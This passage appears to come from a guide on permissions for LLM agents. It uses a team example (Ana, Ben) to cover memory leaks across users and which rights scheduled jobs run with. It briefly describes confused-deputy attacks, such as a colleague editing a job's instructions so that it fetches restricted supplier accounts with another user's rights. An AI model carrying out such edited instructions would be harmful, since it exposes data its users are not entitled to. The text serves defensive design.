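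In matched notes that described earlier sessions, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to 1 when each note named the login's owner. A wrong name brought much of the misuse back, so the framework should take the name from the authenticated sender and not let the model write it. So and colleagues regard such labels as a second layer behind access control, which should prevent an agent from finding Ana's password in Ben's notes in the first place.

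Access control can be simple if users don't need to share memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures blocked leaks from pooled memory: dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owns each search result.

A team that keeps all its members' information separate loses the benefit of a common memory. In tests of agents that each worked for one team member, Gupta and colleagues found that adding both private and shared memory helped the agents gather 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. But the share of restricted details that reached the wrong person rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction. Information that a team treats as common knowledge can also be sensitive. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural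 Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose agent saves one member's experimental methods in a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent's answer could reveal unpublished work.

For Ana and Ben, a sensible default is to store each entry with its author and scope, for example "Ben, his own reports". Ordinary code would then retrieve that entry only for Ben. If the team adopts his definition, someone with authority over the shared memory can change the entry's scope to the school offer. Stored code needs the same label, and the agent should write new code when a request comes from outside the stored code's scope.

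### Whose rights a scheduled job uses

Ana wants the Monday report to run at 3 a.m. and appear in the channel. Nobody is signed in then, so the operator has to choose whose rights the job will use.

| Rights of | When Ana leaves the company | When Ben edits the job |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who created it | it fails or needs a new owner | his instructions run with her rights |
| The agent itself | it continues | his instructions run with the agent's rights |
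| A role made for the job | it continues | his instructions have only the role's rights |

Archestra's *Scheduled Tasks* always run under their creator's permissions. Microsoft's AI development toolkit applies the intersection rule to the permissions of the agent and the person who scheduled the job. As with exchanged tokens, the system should check Ana's current rights at each run, because a login saved in January may not reflect her move to another department in June.

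Running a job with its creator's rights becomes risky when other people can influence the job. If Ben can edit its instructions, he can add a request for the supplier accounts, and the job will fetch them with Ana's rights, even when Ben is offline. The job is then a confused deputy. Microsoft's toolkit separately controls who may edit an agent's configuration, but that wouldn't cover the plan in the project folder, which Ben may edit and the job may read.

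An agent that uses its own rights doesn't depend on Ana. Workday, which makes personnel software, calls this "ambient mode" and intends it for background work. But it brings back the problem of the shared key. At Glean, a workplace search company, everyone who runs an agent with service credentials gets the same permissions, though the log records which person or schedule started each run. The operator still has to restrict such an agent to people who are allowed to see everything it can return.

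A role made for the job can be much narrower. The role for the Monday report might allow only reading delivery dates and posting to one channel. Oracle supports this with service accounts and warns that administrators must grant two permissions. The person setting up the job needs permission to choose the account, and the account needs permission to use the data. If administrators granted the first permission carelessly, Ben could attach a powerful account to his own job. The job fails if somebody deletes the account's stored credential.

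When a job in Microsoft's toolkit stops to ask a question, it continues with the permissions of whoever answers, who may not be its creator. If Ana's job asks a harmless question about the date format and her manager answers, the job could gain access to data Ana can't see and post it in the channel. It would be safer to keep the job's original permissions unless the manager explicitly approves more. Microsoft's Azure agent for incident response comes closer to this. According to Microsoft, it normally uses its own identity and shows a "Grant permissions" button when it needs a user's authority. It can then use that authority for every operation in the current task, but not in other tasks.

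Logs should also include the job's name. In April 2026, an Oracle customer reported in a post on the company's customer forum, *AI Agent Security and Access*, that records made by a scheduled agent carried the name of the person who had created the agent.

A report that only Ana receives can reasonably run with her own rights, as long as the system checks them at each run and nobody else can edit the job. A report for the channel needs its own role, limited to what every member may see. When Ana and Ben invite someone new, the operator may have to narrow that role before the next report runs on Monday.
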